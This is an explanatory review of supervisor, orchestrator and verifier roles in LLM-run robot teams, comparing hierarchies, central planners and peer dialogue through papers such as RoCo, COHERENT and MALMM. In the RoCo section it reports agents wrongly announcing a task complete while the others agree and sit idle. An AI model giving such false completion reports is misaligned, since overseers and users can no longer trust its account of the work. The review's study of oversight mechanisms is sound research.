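# Supervisory and coordination roles in robot teams run by language models: do they improve safety and oversight?

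## What counts as a supervisory role in a team of robots run by language models?

A robot team is two or more robots, physical or simulated, that share a task, such as warehouse machines moving boxes or a drone and a ground rover searching the same site. Engineers have usually tuned the team's coordination to one scenario, so each new task required more engineering. Since 2023, researchers have tried giving part of that work to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, because an LLM can turn an open-ended request into a list of steps. In this field, an LLM agent is a language model that has a role in its prompt, receives observations, and can send messages or choose actions.

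Designers of teams with several LLM agents often place one agent above the others and call it a supervisor, an orchestrator or a task assigner. In the strict sense, a supervisor directs or checks other agents and does not itself act on the world. A supervisor can direct other agents without checking them, although all three names suggest oversight.

### One instruction, from the person to the motors

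In *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Borate, Rai B and colleagues (2025) built a system named CoMuRoS and ran it on real robots. In one test, the team included a four-legged Unitree Go2 and the Waffle, a small wheeled robot with an arm. A person asked for the Go2 to carry a green object to the point (3,0) and for the Waffle to approach a bottle.

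The request goes first to an LLM agent called the Task Manager, the team's supervisor. Its prompt contains the chat history, the latest status reports and a description of what each robot can do. It classifies the request as independent, sequential, coordinated or infeasible, then sends each robot its task in plain language. Each robot's own LLM agent then turns the task into a short Python program built from ready-made functions such as find(object) and reach(object).

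All of this is task planning, which means deciding what each robot should do. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates task planning from motion planning, which generates collision-free paths, and from low-level control, which produces motor commands. In CoMuRoS, the ready-made functions cover both lower layers, using conventional controllers or trained policies. The layers are easier to see in *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023), a system for robot arms in which one motion planner computes trajectories for all the arms together and the joint controllers then follow them.

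During the CoMuRoS test, the experimenters knocked the green object off the Go2. The system detected the event, an LLM classified it as relevant to the task, and the Task Manager received a report. Passing a problem up to a supervisor or a person is called escalation. The Task Manager then wrote a new plan in which the Go2 sat down so the Waffle's arm could reach its back, the Waffle replaced the object, and both robots resumed their original jobs. This worked in nine of ten trials and failed once because the new plan put the steps in the wrong order. Borate and colleagues list classifying tasks, allocating them and replanning as the Task Manager's three main responsibilities, but they don't include judging whether a robot's program is safe to run.

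### Central planner, peer dialogue and hierarchy

CoMuRoS is a hierarchy, one of three basic ways to organise a team. In a hierarchy, the supervisor assigns subtasks, and each robot's own agent chooses the actions and reports back. A central planner is a single agent that sees all the information and chooses every robot's actions. In peer dialogue, each robot has an agent with no authority over the others, and the agents exchange messages until one of them outputs a joint plan.

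*COHERENT* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a hierarchical system, tested mostly in simulation, that shows what the extra layer does. The instruction is to move an apple from a low coffee table to a high dining table. The task assigner, an LLM, tells a robotic dog to pick up the apple and give it to a quadrotor (a small drone), which should fly it to a robotic arm at the dining table. The dog's own agent receives only the dog's subtask and a list of actions the dog can currently perform. If the assigner tells the dog to grab an apple that is still out of range, the dog stays where it is and its agent reports why. The assigner then revises the plan, and the loop repeats until the apple arrives.

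On 40 simulated tasks, COHERENT succeeded in 97.5% of cases, against 62.5% for a central planner and 60% for the better of two peer-dialogue designs. The paper's ablation (an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributed) suggests that this advantage came largely from the supervising assigner's record of earlier plans and feedback, rather than from the chain of command itself. When Liu, Tang and colleagues removed that record from the assigner's prompt, success fell to 75%. On the hardest tasks, which need all three kinds of robot, it fell from 100% to 46.7%, below both the central planner and the better dialogue design.

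Mixed structures are also common. In *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023) compared a central planner and peer dialogue with two hybrids on grid-like warehouse puzzles with up to 32 robots. In the stronger hybrid, a central planner drafts the next action for every robot, the agents under it each check their own robot's part, and the planner redrafts until they all agree. In the puzzle closest to a real warehouse, the success rate was 0% for dialogue, 15% for the central planner and 62.5% for this hybrid. These results used the mid-2023 version of GPT-4, which had a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, and a dialogue that exceeded the limit counted as a failure. Current models have much larger limits, so the gap between dialogue and the other structures may have narrowed.

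Central planning has a weakness that is less likely to have gone away. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) objects that coordination under a central planner depends entirely on how capable the central model is. Chen and colleagues' data support this. When the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the central planner's success at a box-lifting task dropped from 90% to 12.5%, and the success of the hybrid, which includes local checks, dropped from 100% to 20%. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, see the same problem in software agents under an orchestrator. The agents given subtasks generally cannot see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, all their work suffers.

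### Four jobs that share one title

A team's structure shows who talks to whom, but not what the agent at the top is for. The term "supervisor" covers at least four jobs.

- Routing: who acts next? In MALMM, where several LLM agents drive a single robot arm, the supervisor picks the agent that takes the next turn.
- Delegating: who does what? COHERENT's task assigner gives the dog the pick-up and the quadrotor the flight.
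- Verifying: is this plan or result acceptable? The robots' agents in Chen and colleagues' hybrid examine the central plan and report a collision before it happens.
- Authorising: may this action run now? Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, use a fixed program that will not let a four-legged carrier leave until a humanoid has loaded it.

Only verifying and authorising are safety functions by design, because only they can end in a refusal. Even a router or delegator that works perfectly still chooses who acts next or who does the work. A good choice may prevent an accident, as when the Task Manager had the Go2 sit before the handover, but its purpose is to get the job done. Delegation can even remove people and language models from decisions about what robots do. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026), an LLM hands control of some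 robots to multi-robot algorithms and writes subtasks only for the rest.

Whether a verifier (a component that judges if a plan or result is acceptable) counts as supervisory also depends on what it checks. In Chen and colleagues' system, a program verifier, made of fixed code, checks that each plan has the right format and uses available actions, but some of those actions cause collisions. Finding a safe plan is left to the language models. In the hybrid, the robots' agents are model verifiers, which are themselves LLMs. They can catch a collision that the format check lets through, but they can also miss one.

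Verifying and authorising differ mainly in timing and power. A verifier may approve a plan minutes before anything moves, while an authoriser rules on one action at the moment it would start and holds the only switch. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues give a reason why the earlier check cannot replace the later one: a rover's destination may not exist until a drone has finished searching, and nobody can validate a value that nothing has produced yet. Their LLM therefore only proposes steps. Before each one, the fixed program checks five things:

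1. the robot has the skill;
2. the arguments are valid and match what the user asked for;
3. the step is next in the agreed order;
4. the robot's state permits it;
5. any value that had to come from an earlier step has arrived.

They also tried putting the robots' skills and the workflow rules in the LLM's prompt instead of using the fixed program, but more than 20% of dispatched actions were still invalid. With the fixed program in charge, there were no false dispatches in either a simulated drone-and-rover search or tests on a physical humanoid and quadruped. A guardrail, which checks a proposed action against safety rules as the system runs, has much the same power over a single robot.

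A robot can have the authority to refuse requests without being at the top of the team's hierarchy. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) treats the right to ask and the right to execute as separate permissions, so an agent with full authority to delegate may have no authority to make a robot act. If one robot carrying a package needs another to open a secured door, the robot at the door evaluates the request under its own policies and may accept, defer, negotiate or reject it.

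### Finishing the task and avoiding harm

*Physical Agentic AI* reports zero broken rules. That count doesn't cover hazards that nobody wrote into the rules, but it is closer to a safety measurement than most numbers in this literature, which measure task success.

A robot team can complete its task unsafely or fail without causing harm. COHERENT's benchmark counts a task as successful if every object reaches its place within twice the ideal number of steps, regardless of what happens on the way. It would therefore score a success if the quadrotor delivered the apple on time after passing a few centimetres from somebody's face, and a failure if the robot dog stood still until the step budget ran out because its instruction made no sense.

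Chen and colleagues count collisions as failures, but their failure rate is only a limited measure of safety because a run also fails if the conversation gets too long, the agents never agree, the format check keeps rejecting the output or the steps run out. The central planner's 85% failure rate in the warehouse puzzle therefore combines runs in which robots crashed with runs in which they never moved. Two of the four puzzles cannot produce a collision, so a higher success rate in those two would show that a supervisor coordinates well, but not that it prevents crashes.

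### Why robots differ from software agents

Most of what researchers know about supervising LLM agents comes from teams of agents that write code or documents. *From Virtual Agents to Robot Teams* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2025) compares these teams with robot teams in high-stakes settings along seven dimensions, condensed here.

| Dimension | Software agents on virtual tasks | Robots on high-stakes tasks |
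|---|---|---|
| What an agent is | A program, created on demand and often interchangeable | A physical machine, limited in number, that stays on the team |
| Configuration | One function, invoked when needed | A stable role with a cluster of related functions |
| Role boundaries | Fluid: a writing agent may run a web search | Set by hardware and authority: a display robot does not navigate |
| Accountability | Hard to trace a poor result to one agent | Each failure traceable to a robot and a step |
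| Early failure | Later steps can go ahead with gaps | Later steps often cannot start |
| Tools | Shared between agents | Built into one robot |
| Success | Quality or usefulness of the final output | Correct execution, order, reporting and role compliance |

The test case is a simulated emergency department. A navigation robot brings a healthcare worker to the patient's room, a second robot scans the worker's ID, and a third displays the updated care team on a screen. A manager agent delegates to the three robots and validates their results. In the scripted failure, the worker is busy and does not answer. No one reaches the room, so there is no ID to scan and no new team member to display. A writing agent that is missing a source can carry on and produce a weaker report, but here the manager has to find a substitute or escalate to a human.

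It also has fewer ways to recover from a failure than a supervisor of software agents. It cannot create another navigation robot, and the display robot cannot take over the escort. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues point out that software orchestration typically assumes a failed tool call can be reversed or easily retried, but a physical action often cannot be. Borate and colleagues report a mild example from one experiment, in which an arm pushed a ball off a table and it missed the box meant to catch it. No robot on the team could put the ball back, so the Task Manager assigned that step to the user.

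Li and colleagues add that tests of software agents tend to assume that actions always succeed, observation is perfect, and messages arrive intact and immediately. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 did well on empty grids but found workable paths for eight agents in only 20% of trials on a map with rooms, and in none of the trials in a maze. GPT-4 is an old model, so the exact figures are probably out of date, but the assumptions fail for robots whatever model runs them.

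The accountability row describes what a hospital needs more than what robot teams already deliver, and it depends on distinguishing two kinds of "multi-agent" system, those with several agents running one robot and those with several robots working together. MALMM's agents all control one arm, so they can disagree about a plan but can't collide, and they are not a robot team. Qin and colleagues argue against combining the two kinds by splitting each robot in a team into agents for planning, communication and recovery. When a door fails to open, an investigator then has to establish which agent inside which robot was at fault, and the agents inside the robot have to settle which of them should start the recovery before it can begin. In their alternative, each robot answers to the rest of the team as a single agent, whatever software it runs inside, and a failure is escalated from the robot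 to a peer, then to the fleet, then to a person. In their comparison, this design beat the split one by 2.91 standard deviations on how locally governance stays and by 4.88 on how well the system contains recovery. Such wide gaps suggest that the measures follow almost directly from the architecture. The results are evidence about who answers for a failure, but they don't show whether fewer failures injure people.

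## How does RoCo coordinate several robots without a supervisor?

RoCo, published by Mandi and colleagues in July 2023, gives each robot arm its own LLM agent. With no supervisor, the agents discuss what to do next and assign tasks among themselves. Fixed code then checks their plan before any arm moves, and only this code can reject it.

### One round of dialogue

The system works in rounds, each of which should end with one action for every robot. Sort Cubes, one of the test tasks, shows why the agents need to talk. Seven panels stand in a row in front of three arms named Alice, Bob and Chad. Alice reaches panels 1 to 3, Bob reaches 3 to 5 and Chad reaches 5 to 7. Alice has to put a blue block on panel 2. If the block is on panel 5, only Bob can bring it within Alice's reach, by moving it to panel 3.

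Each time an agent speaks, the system sends GPT-4 a new prompt with up to six parts. For Alice's agent, they are:

1. the task context (three robots must sort three blocks onto the right panels);
2. the round history, meaning earlier discussions and the actions that followed;
3. the agent's capability (Alice can only use panels 1 to 3);
4. the communication instruction, which covers how to answer the others and format a plan;
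5. the current observation, including what the other agents have said so far in this discussion;
6. feedback on why the last plan failed, if one did.

An agent must end its reply by either passing the discussion on or summarising everyone's actions as a final plan. It may propose a final plan only after every agent has spoken at least once in that discussion, and the number of exchanges is capped. The last agent to speak therefore writes the team's plan. In the example, a sensible plan would have Bob move the blue block to panel 3 while Alice and Chad wait. The agents do not vote on the plan, and no separate agent compares it with what the others said.

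### Five checks before anything moves

The code runs its checks in a fixed order, and each one assumes that the plan has passed those before it.

1. Parsing: does the text follow the required format and contain all the required keywords?
2. Task constraints: does each action obey the rules of the task and the limits of the robot? A plan in which Alice picks up a block from panel 5 fails here.
3. Inverse kinematics: can each arm reach its target pose?
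4. Collision: would the arms hit anything in those poses?
5. Waypoints: if the plan includes a path, can the arms reach every intermediate point without a collision, and are the points evenly spaced?

Inverse kinematics converts a desired gripper position and angle into joint angles. A plan may specify where the gripper should be, but the motors control how far the shoulder, elbow and wrist bend. If no set of joint angles puts the gripper there, the target is out of reach. The collision check also needs these angles, because two arms can collide at the elbows even when their grippers are well apart.

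When a check fails, the code adds the reason to every agent's prompt and the agents start a new discussion. If they run out of attempts without producing a valid plan, the round ends and no arm moves. The team fails the task if this happens too often.

A plan that passes goes to a motion planner, which searches for a safe route between the starting pose and the target pose. The planner treats all the arms as one machine. A six-joint arm and a seven-joint arm together have 13 joint angles, so a single point in a 13-dimensional space describes the pose of both. The planner samples points at random, rejects those where an arm would hit an obstacle or the other arm, and links the rest until it has a continuous path from start to goal. This search gets much harder with every added arm. In two of the tasks, the agents help by proposing waypoints for the grippers. Mandi and colleagues found that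 these waypoints made planning much faster when an arm was placing an object, but had no clear benefit when it was picking one up.

### A rejected plan and its repair

The most detailed example of feedback in the RoCo paper comes from a side experiment in which one GPT-4 model planned paths for several agents through a three-dimensional grid. The agents held no dialogue, but the model received feedback on failed plans in the same way. An agent called Bob had to go from cell (9,9,5) to cell (7,1,4), and GPT-4's path included a step from (7,4,5) straight to (7,1,5). The code rejected the plan because consecutive cells must be exactly one step apart, and it returned that pair as the reason. The smallest repair is to add (7,3,5) and (7,2,5), provided both are free. The rule also protects against collisions, because a check of only the listed cells would miss an obstacle in the two that Bob skipped.

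GPT-4 found valid paths in 86.7% of 30 runs when allowed up to five attempts, and took 2.73 attempts on average. It did worse on a larger grid.

A collision between two arms is harder to interpret, because the agents have to work out which arm should move differently. In the original RoCo, they get the code's failure message and must find the remedy themselves. *Integrating Retrospective Framework in Multi-Robot Collaboration* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second language model to RoCo's code to help with this. In the paper's example, one arm's path is too low, so it hits the other arm. The added model identifies the low path as the cause and suggests raising it by 0.5, and the robots' agents see both comments in their next discussion.

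### What feedback and history contribute

Mandi and colleagues built RoCoBench, a set of six simulated tabletop tasks, to test the system. The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-4 agents finished the task within the allowed number of rounds. The central planner in the last column also runs on GPT-4 and receives the same feedback.

| Task | Full dialogue | Dialogue without feedback | Dialogue without history | Central planner |
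|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack Grocery: two arms fill a bin | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Arrange Cabinet: two arms hold the doors, a third takes out the cups | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Sweep Floor: one arm has a broom, the other a dustpan | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Make Sandwich: two robots stack ingredients in order | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Sort Cubes: three arms pass blocks along a row | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
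| Move Rope: two arms lift a rope over a wall | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The paper reports 20 runs per task, but exactly 20 runs cannot produce a score of 0.93, so the number probably varied. The margins of error reach 0.13, so small differences between scores in the table mean little.

Removing feedback cut success from 0.80 to 0.35 on Make Sandwich and from 0.93 to 0.53 on Sort Cubes, even though the runs without feedback had twice the usual episode length to make up for losing the chance to replan within a round. Feedback made no difference on Sweep Floor. Agents with feedback averaged 1.0 attempts per round on that task, so their first plan almost always passed and there were few failures to explain.

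In the runs without feedback, the code still discarded plans that failed the checks but didn't tell the agents what was wrong. This ablation therefore measures how much it helps to explain a rejection, rather than how much the checks themselves help. Neither ablation let a failed plan through to the arms, so we can't tell from the scores how many collisions the checks prevented.

Removing the history of earlier rounds had less consistent effects. The success rate rose from 0.75 to 1.00 on Arrange Cabinet but fell from 0.95 to zero on Sweep Floor. The Sweep Floor agents still averaged 1.0 attempts per round, so nearly all their plans passed the checks, but they never finished the task. The code checks that the arms can carry out a plan but doesn't check whether the plan brings the team closer to its goal.

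The same gap let through a coordination failure that Mandi and colleagues found in the transcripts. Alice's agent wrongly announced that the task was complete. Bob's and Chad's agents could have corrected the mistake, but they agreed and congratulated everyone, and all three waited for several rounds with the work unfinished. The physical checks did not catch this because waiting is a permitted action and cannot cause a collision.

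The history in the prompt can also mislead the robots when the scene changes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration*, ran RoCo with GPT-4-Turbo on a harder version of Make Sandwich, where its success rate over ten runs was 80%. When they reset the scene after three steps without telling the agents, the history no longer matched the scene and the success rate fell to zero. It recovered to 50% when they told the agents about the reset. Their own method, in which a trained neural network scores each proposed action before execution, succeeded in every run with or without the reset. However, the network learns from data collected on the task, an advantage RoCo lacks.

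### Peers against a central planner

The central planner beat the full dialogue on four of the six RoCoBench tasks and lost on Sort Cubes and Move Rope. Its clearest win was on Pack Grocery (0.82 against 0.44), where the agents must propose waypoints as well as actions. Mandi and colleagues say the central planner was better at using feedback to correct individual coordinates. On Sort Cubes, it made mistakes when trying to satisfy every robot's constraints at once, while the agents in the dialogue found ways to help each other. It may have helped the dialogue that each agent kept track of only one robot's reach. Pooling hidden information about the blocks cannot explain the result, because every agent could already see where they all were.

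In a larger comparison later in 2023, Chen and colleagues got a much worse result for dialogue. They ran each structure 40 times per task, always with at least four robots. Two of the structures were hybrids. In the stronger one, the robots' agents check a central plan. In the weaker one, a central planner writes a draft, and the robots' agents then discuss it as peers.

| Task | Peer dialogue | Central draft, then peer dialogue | Central planner | Central planner with local checks |
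|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes between cells | 25% | 52.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Moving boxes, one per corner | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Warehouse | 0% | 5% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Lifting boxes together | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 100% |

The dialogue did better on every task with a central draft, but a central planner with no discussion did better still. Local agents improved on the central planner only when each could object to its own robot's action and one planner made the revisions. In the transcripts of open discussion, agents repeated one another, kept proposing the same action and took many turns to commit to anything, which may explain these results. In successful runs of the lifting task, the dialogue used about 50 times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) as the central planner, and the hybrid with local checks used about 22 times as many.

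Chen and colleagues treat RoCo as an example of their dialogue design, but their test is harsher in three ways. Their teams are larger than RoCoBench's, which have two or three robots. RoCo's code rejects a plan if it predicts a collision and lets the agents try again, whereas Chen and colleagues' format check doesn't catch collisions, and a collision ends the run. Most importantly, their agents all know the whole environment and what every robot can do, so they have little need for dialogue. In RoCoBench's Make Sandwich task, each agent sees only the food on its own side of the table and has to ask about the rest.

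The central planner also has less trouble when a task is small and robots rarely get in each other's way. Chen and colleagues simulated three or six arms in three dimensions, each in its own workspace, and both the central planner and the hybrid with local checks succeeded every time. The central planner's disadvantage appeared mainly with more robots or harder tasks. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern across the systems they surveyed, with central planning getting sharply worse as teams grow. They also report that fully decentralised planning needs a lot of communication and often underperforms.

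### Do newer models change the result?

RoCo's results depend heavily on the model behind the agents, and its GPT-4 scores are now mainly of historical interest. When Liang and colleagues ran its released code with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, success rates on five tasks ranged from 7% to 33%. The lowest was on Sweep Floor, which GPT-4 agents had finished 95% of the time. Adding a critic raised every score, but only by 6 to 13 percentage points, about the size of the margins of error. The dialogue rules and checks were unchanged, so the protocol did not make up for the weaker model.

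Stronger models have not removed the advantage of a central planner that sees everything. *Tool-RoCo* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt Arrange Cabinet, Pack Grocery and Sort Cubes so that agents act by choosing commands from a menu. The team completed all three tasks with GPT-5 as the central planner, but none when each robot had its own GPT-5 agent acting on local information. On Arrange Cabinet, the share of commands that the robots could carry out fell from 76% with the central planner to 21% with separate agents.

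The separate agents had no equivalent of RoCo's discussion, which weakens this result as evidence against RoCo. In another version, a single agent started the task and could bring in others by command. With this setup, GPT-5 completed Arrange Cabinet and Pack Grocery but failed Sort Cubes, and the three smaller or older models failed all three tasks. The experiment used only five episodes per task, and each result is reported as a win or a loss, so it provides little evidence about reliability.

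The most recent comparison, *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), uses different tasks. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 897 simulated household tasks with two to four agents. Simple communication closed only part of the gap between decentralised agents and a central planner. Larger teams did worse, especially with weaker open models. Removing the camera images made little difference, which suggests that the main difficulty was planning as a team, not recognising objects.

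*CoCoBench* also scores how well the agents coordinated, separately from whether they finished. When several agents need the same knife, for example, the score is

(1 − c/a) × min(1, R/L)

where a is the number of attempts to use the knife, c is the number of attempts that clashed, R is the length of a reference solution and L is the number of steps the team took. A team that clashes on two of ten attempts and otherwise matches the reference scores 0.8, even though its success rate for that task is 100%. A clash here means a conflict over a tool and not an injury, but RoCoBench's main results do not record even that much about what happens on the way to the goal.

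### What RoCoBench leaves out

RoCo's checks depend on accurate information about the scene, so a collision check cannot protect an object that the camera has missed. In simulation, the code has the exact position of every object and arm. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers test such systems, notes that RoCoBench supplies this information as text or structured data and does not test perception. When Mandi and colleagues tried RoCo on a real arm with a human partner, errors in object detection were the main limitation.

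The arms also run open-loop, meaning they follow the planned trajectory to the end without correcting it. Mandi and colleagues report that small errors in the motion can knock an object over. The agents cannot intervene, because they see a description of the scene only between rounds. They would also be slow to respond, since each reply requires a query to a language model, and the paper acknowledges that this delay makes RoCo a poor fit for fast-changing tasks.

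None of the benchmark's three measures (success rate, number of steps in successful runs and number of attempts at a plan) would show the damage.

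## What does the supervisor in MALMM add?

*MALMM* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2024) compares versions of its system with and without a supervisor. RoCo's ablations can't test what a supervisor contributes, because RoCo doesn't have one. MALMM's three LLM agents share one arm, so the comparison is evidence about how to divide work between agents, not about robot teams.

### Who sees what, and who decides

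In Empty Container, one of the test tasks, the arm must move three items from a large container into a yellow one. Four components take turns.

| Component | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Planner (LLM) | The task, the position and size of every object, and rules for grasping and avoiding collisions | A list of steps, then a judgement on whether they worked and a new plan if they didn't |
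| Coder (LLM) | The Planner's steps and four functions: move the gripper, open it, close it, end the task | Python code for one step at a time |
| Code Executor (fixed program) | The Coder's Python | Movement of the arm, then the new object positions or an error message |
| Supervisor (LLM) | The task, the starting positions, a short description of the Planner's and Coder's roles, and the whole conversation | The name of the agent or tool that acts next |

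The Planner is responsible for detecting failures. It is prompted to compare each object's position before and after a step. If the gripper has closed and risen but the item is still in the large container, the grasp failed and the Planner has to write new steps.

The Supervisor's job is to choose which agent goes next. Its prompt makes it "responsible for overseeing the collaboration between two agents", but doesn't define an unacceptable plan or include an instruction to stop one. In the log of an Empty Container run that Singh and colleagues published, the Supervisor passes on the task and then only names the next speaker.

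Singh and colleagues built MALMM with AutoGen, a software library for LLM agents. *AutoGen* (2023) describes a group-chat manager that repeatedly selects a speaker, collects the reply and broadcasts it to the others. In a pilot study on 12 complex tasks, a role-play prompt for the manager led to more successes and fewer model calls than a prompt based only on the task. The way a manager routes messages can therefore affect whether a group finishes its work, even if the manager adds nothing to the content.

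### Why not use a fixed order?

Without a Supervisor, control passes in a fixed cycle from the Planner to the Coder to the Code Executor and back to the Planner. This works if every agent does its part each time. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the Coder should write code to grasp an object but writes only the part that moves the gripper towards it. In the fixed cycle, the Planner runs next and has to plan around a half-finished step. The Supervisor can instead call the Coder again to complete the code before control returns to the Planner.

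In a similar case from the log, the arm was holding the second item when the Coder wrote a command that used the yellow container's orientation without defining it. The Executor returned an error, and the Supervisor named the Coder as the next speaker. The Coder added the orientation but left out the target position, which it had defined only in the failed code, so the Executor returned another error. The Supervisor called the Coder once more, and the third attempt worked. The Planner took no part in the repair.

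A simple rule that returns control to the Coder after every crash would have handled both errors the same way. It would not have caught the forgotten grasp, because code that only approaches an object runs without an error. Singh and colleagues compared their Supervisor with the fixed cycle but not with such a rule, so their experiment can't show whether the router needs to be a language model.

Some of the benefit may come from giving the Coder another attempt. *CaP-X* (2026), which tests coding agents on robot manipulation, found that agents could often recover from code errors and unstable grasps when they received feedback over several turns. Those agents needed a chance to try again, which a fixed program could also provide.

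The Supervisor's routing also determines when the Planner checks for failures. The paper says the Planner evaluates the outcome after every intermediate step, but in the log it takes a turn only at the start and after each item has reached the yellow container. Between those turns, the Coder reads the new positions and concludes that a grasp has worked. If the Coder misreads them and the Supervisor keeps selecting it, the Planner doesn't get a turn to detect the failure.

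*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, adds two conditions for routing to work. The dispatcher must have information about what each executor can and cannot do, and the previous step must leave the robot in a state from which the chosen executor can start. The MALMM Supervisor has a description of one or two sentences for each of its two agents, the Planner and the Coder. That is probably enough for agents with such different jobs, but a team of robots with overlapping skills would need more detailed descriptions.

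### The ablation

Singh and colleagues tested four versions, all using GPT-4-Turbo, on Empty Container and on Stack Blocks, in which the arm builds a tower. Feedback means that the agents receive new object positions as they work. Without it, the single agent writes the whole program in advance.

| Version | Stack Blocks | Empty Container |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no feedback | 0.08 | 0.12 |
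| Single agent with feedback | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Planner and Coder in a fixed cycle | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Planner and Coder with a Supervisor | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Feedback added 12 percentage points on Stack Blocks and 24 on Empty Container. Splitting the single agent into a Planner and a Coder added 16 and 12 points on the same two tasks. Replacing the fixed cycle with a Supervisor added 20 points on Stack Blocks and 16 on Empty Container.

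We can't use these numbers to rank the components by importance, because a component's gain can depend on which others are already present, as *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) notes about its own step-by-step additions. Feedback might have added more, or less, to a system that already had a Planner and a Coder. The Supervisor's result is easier to interpret because it was added last, so the bottom two rows compare the finished system with and without it.

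The Supervisor produced a larger gain on Stack Blocks than on Empty Container, but Singh and colleagues had developed their prompts on Stack Blocks. They used those prompts unchanged on the other tasks, so Empty Container is the fairer test.

### How strong is the evidence?

The main evaluation used 25 episodes per task. The paper doesn't give the number for the ablation, but it was probably also 25, because every ablation score is a multiple of 1/25. In that case, the Supervisor raised successes from 9 to 14 on Stack Blocks and from 12 to 16 on Empty Container.

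Differences of four or five episodes can easily arise by chance. For success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent episodes, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The gain from adding the Supervisor is 0.20 ± 0.27 on Stack Blocks (about −0.07 to 0.47) and 0.16 ± 0.27 on Empty Container (about −0.11 to 0.43). Both intervals include zero. Combining the two tasks gives a gain of 0.18, with an interval of about −0.01 to 0.37, which only just includes zero. The Supervisor probably helped, but the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one.

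A paired test could get more information from the same runs if both versions faced the same 25 starting arrangements. McNemar's test uses only the episodes in which one version succeeded and the other failed, because the rest don't show which version is better. In the most favourable case on Stack Blocks, there would be five such episodes, and the Supervisor version would have succeeded in all of them. If neither version is better, the chance of a split at least that uneven is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. For four out of four on Empty Container, it is about 0.13. Neither task alone could therefore show a significant difference at the usual 0.05 threshold.

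Across the two tasks, the Supervisor version succeeded in nine more episodes than the fixed cycle. That difference would be statistically significant if the fixed cycle succeeded in no more than four episodes that the Supervisor version failed. Singh and colleagues report only totals and don't say whether the episodes were matched, so readers can't run the test.

With 100 episodes per version and the same success rates, the intervals would be half as wide and would exclude zero on both tasks. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* uses a better design. It removes one group of components at a time from a mobile robot's software, runs every version on the same 100 episodes, and reports paired intervals and McNemar tests.

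### Results for the whole system

The paper's best-known result is an average success rate of 0.81 over nine tasks, against 0.50 for a single agent. The single-agent average should be 0.48. In the first version of the paper, Singh and colleagues reported the single agent's success rate on the Empty Container task as 0.48 in the main table and 0.36 in the ablation. They changed the main table to 0.36 in the revised version but did not update the average.

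The revision, which Singh and colleagues presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2025, added tests on a real Franka arm. In ten attempts at each of five tasks, MALMM succeeded 28 times and the single agent 13 times. The difference in success rate is too large to put down to chance, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.48. However, MALMM differs from the single agent in two ways: it has a Supervisor, and it splits the work between a Planner and a Coder. Singh and colleagues didn't run the fixed cycle on the real arm or on the other seven simulated tasks, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered.

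The choice of model matters too. With the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the full system averaged 0.70. It scored 0.32 on Stack Blocks, below the 0.36 that the fixed cycle scored with GPT-4-Turbo and no Supervisor.

### Has anyone isolated the supervisor since?

*MALLVI* (Taji, Mahdinezhad Kashani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival system, is the closest thing to a replication. It reports results for MALMM on the same nine tasks, with 100 repetitions each. Averaged over the tasks, MALMM succeeded 76% of the time, against 46% for a single agent. This supports the advantage of the whole system, but none of the conditions tests MALMM without its Supervisor.

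Taji and colleagues' own system runs its agents in a fixed order, normally with an agent that checks each result and triggers retries. Without that agent, it scored higher than MALMM on Stack Blocks (78% vs. 47%) but lower on Empty Container (42% vs. 59%). A fixed order evidently doesn't always lead to a lower score. The two systems also locate objects and choose grasps differently, so the comparison doesn't show what a Supervisor would add to either.

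*AURORA* (2025) does test the effect of routing separately, in a system whose five agents design controllers for simulated machines, including a seven-joint arm. When a controller's performance drops, the system diagnoses the problem and reruns only the relevant part of the process. Rerunning everything instead roughly doubled the time to reach a solution, but raised the average tracking error only from 6.52% to 7.20%. With five runs per configuration, that difference is weak evidence that routing reduces error. Removing the loop that judges and revises the code hurt performance much more, as no run then produced a stable controller for the arm.

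Other experiments remove several jobs at once. In *VoLo* (2026), an orchestrator directs a model trained to turn images and instructions into robot movements. Leading models in that role raised success by 19 to 29 percentage points over the movement model alone, while a small open model raised it by 7. The orchestrator also monitors the work and recovers from mistakes, so the gain can't be credited to routing alone. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) does study several robots, and its success rate fell from about 0.84 to 0.25 when a single agent replaced the hierarchy. That change removed both the supervising role and the division of work, so the loss combines their effects.

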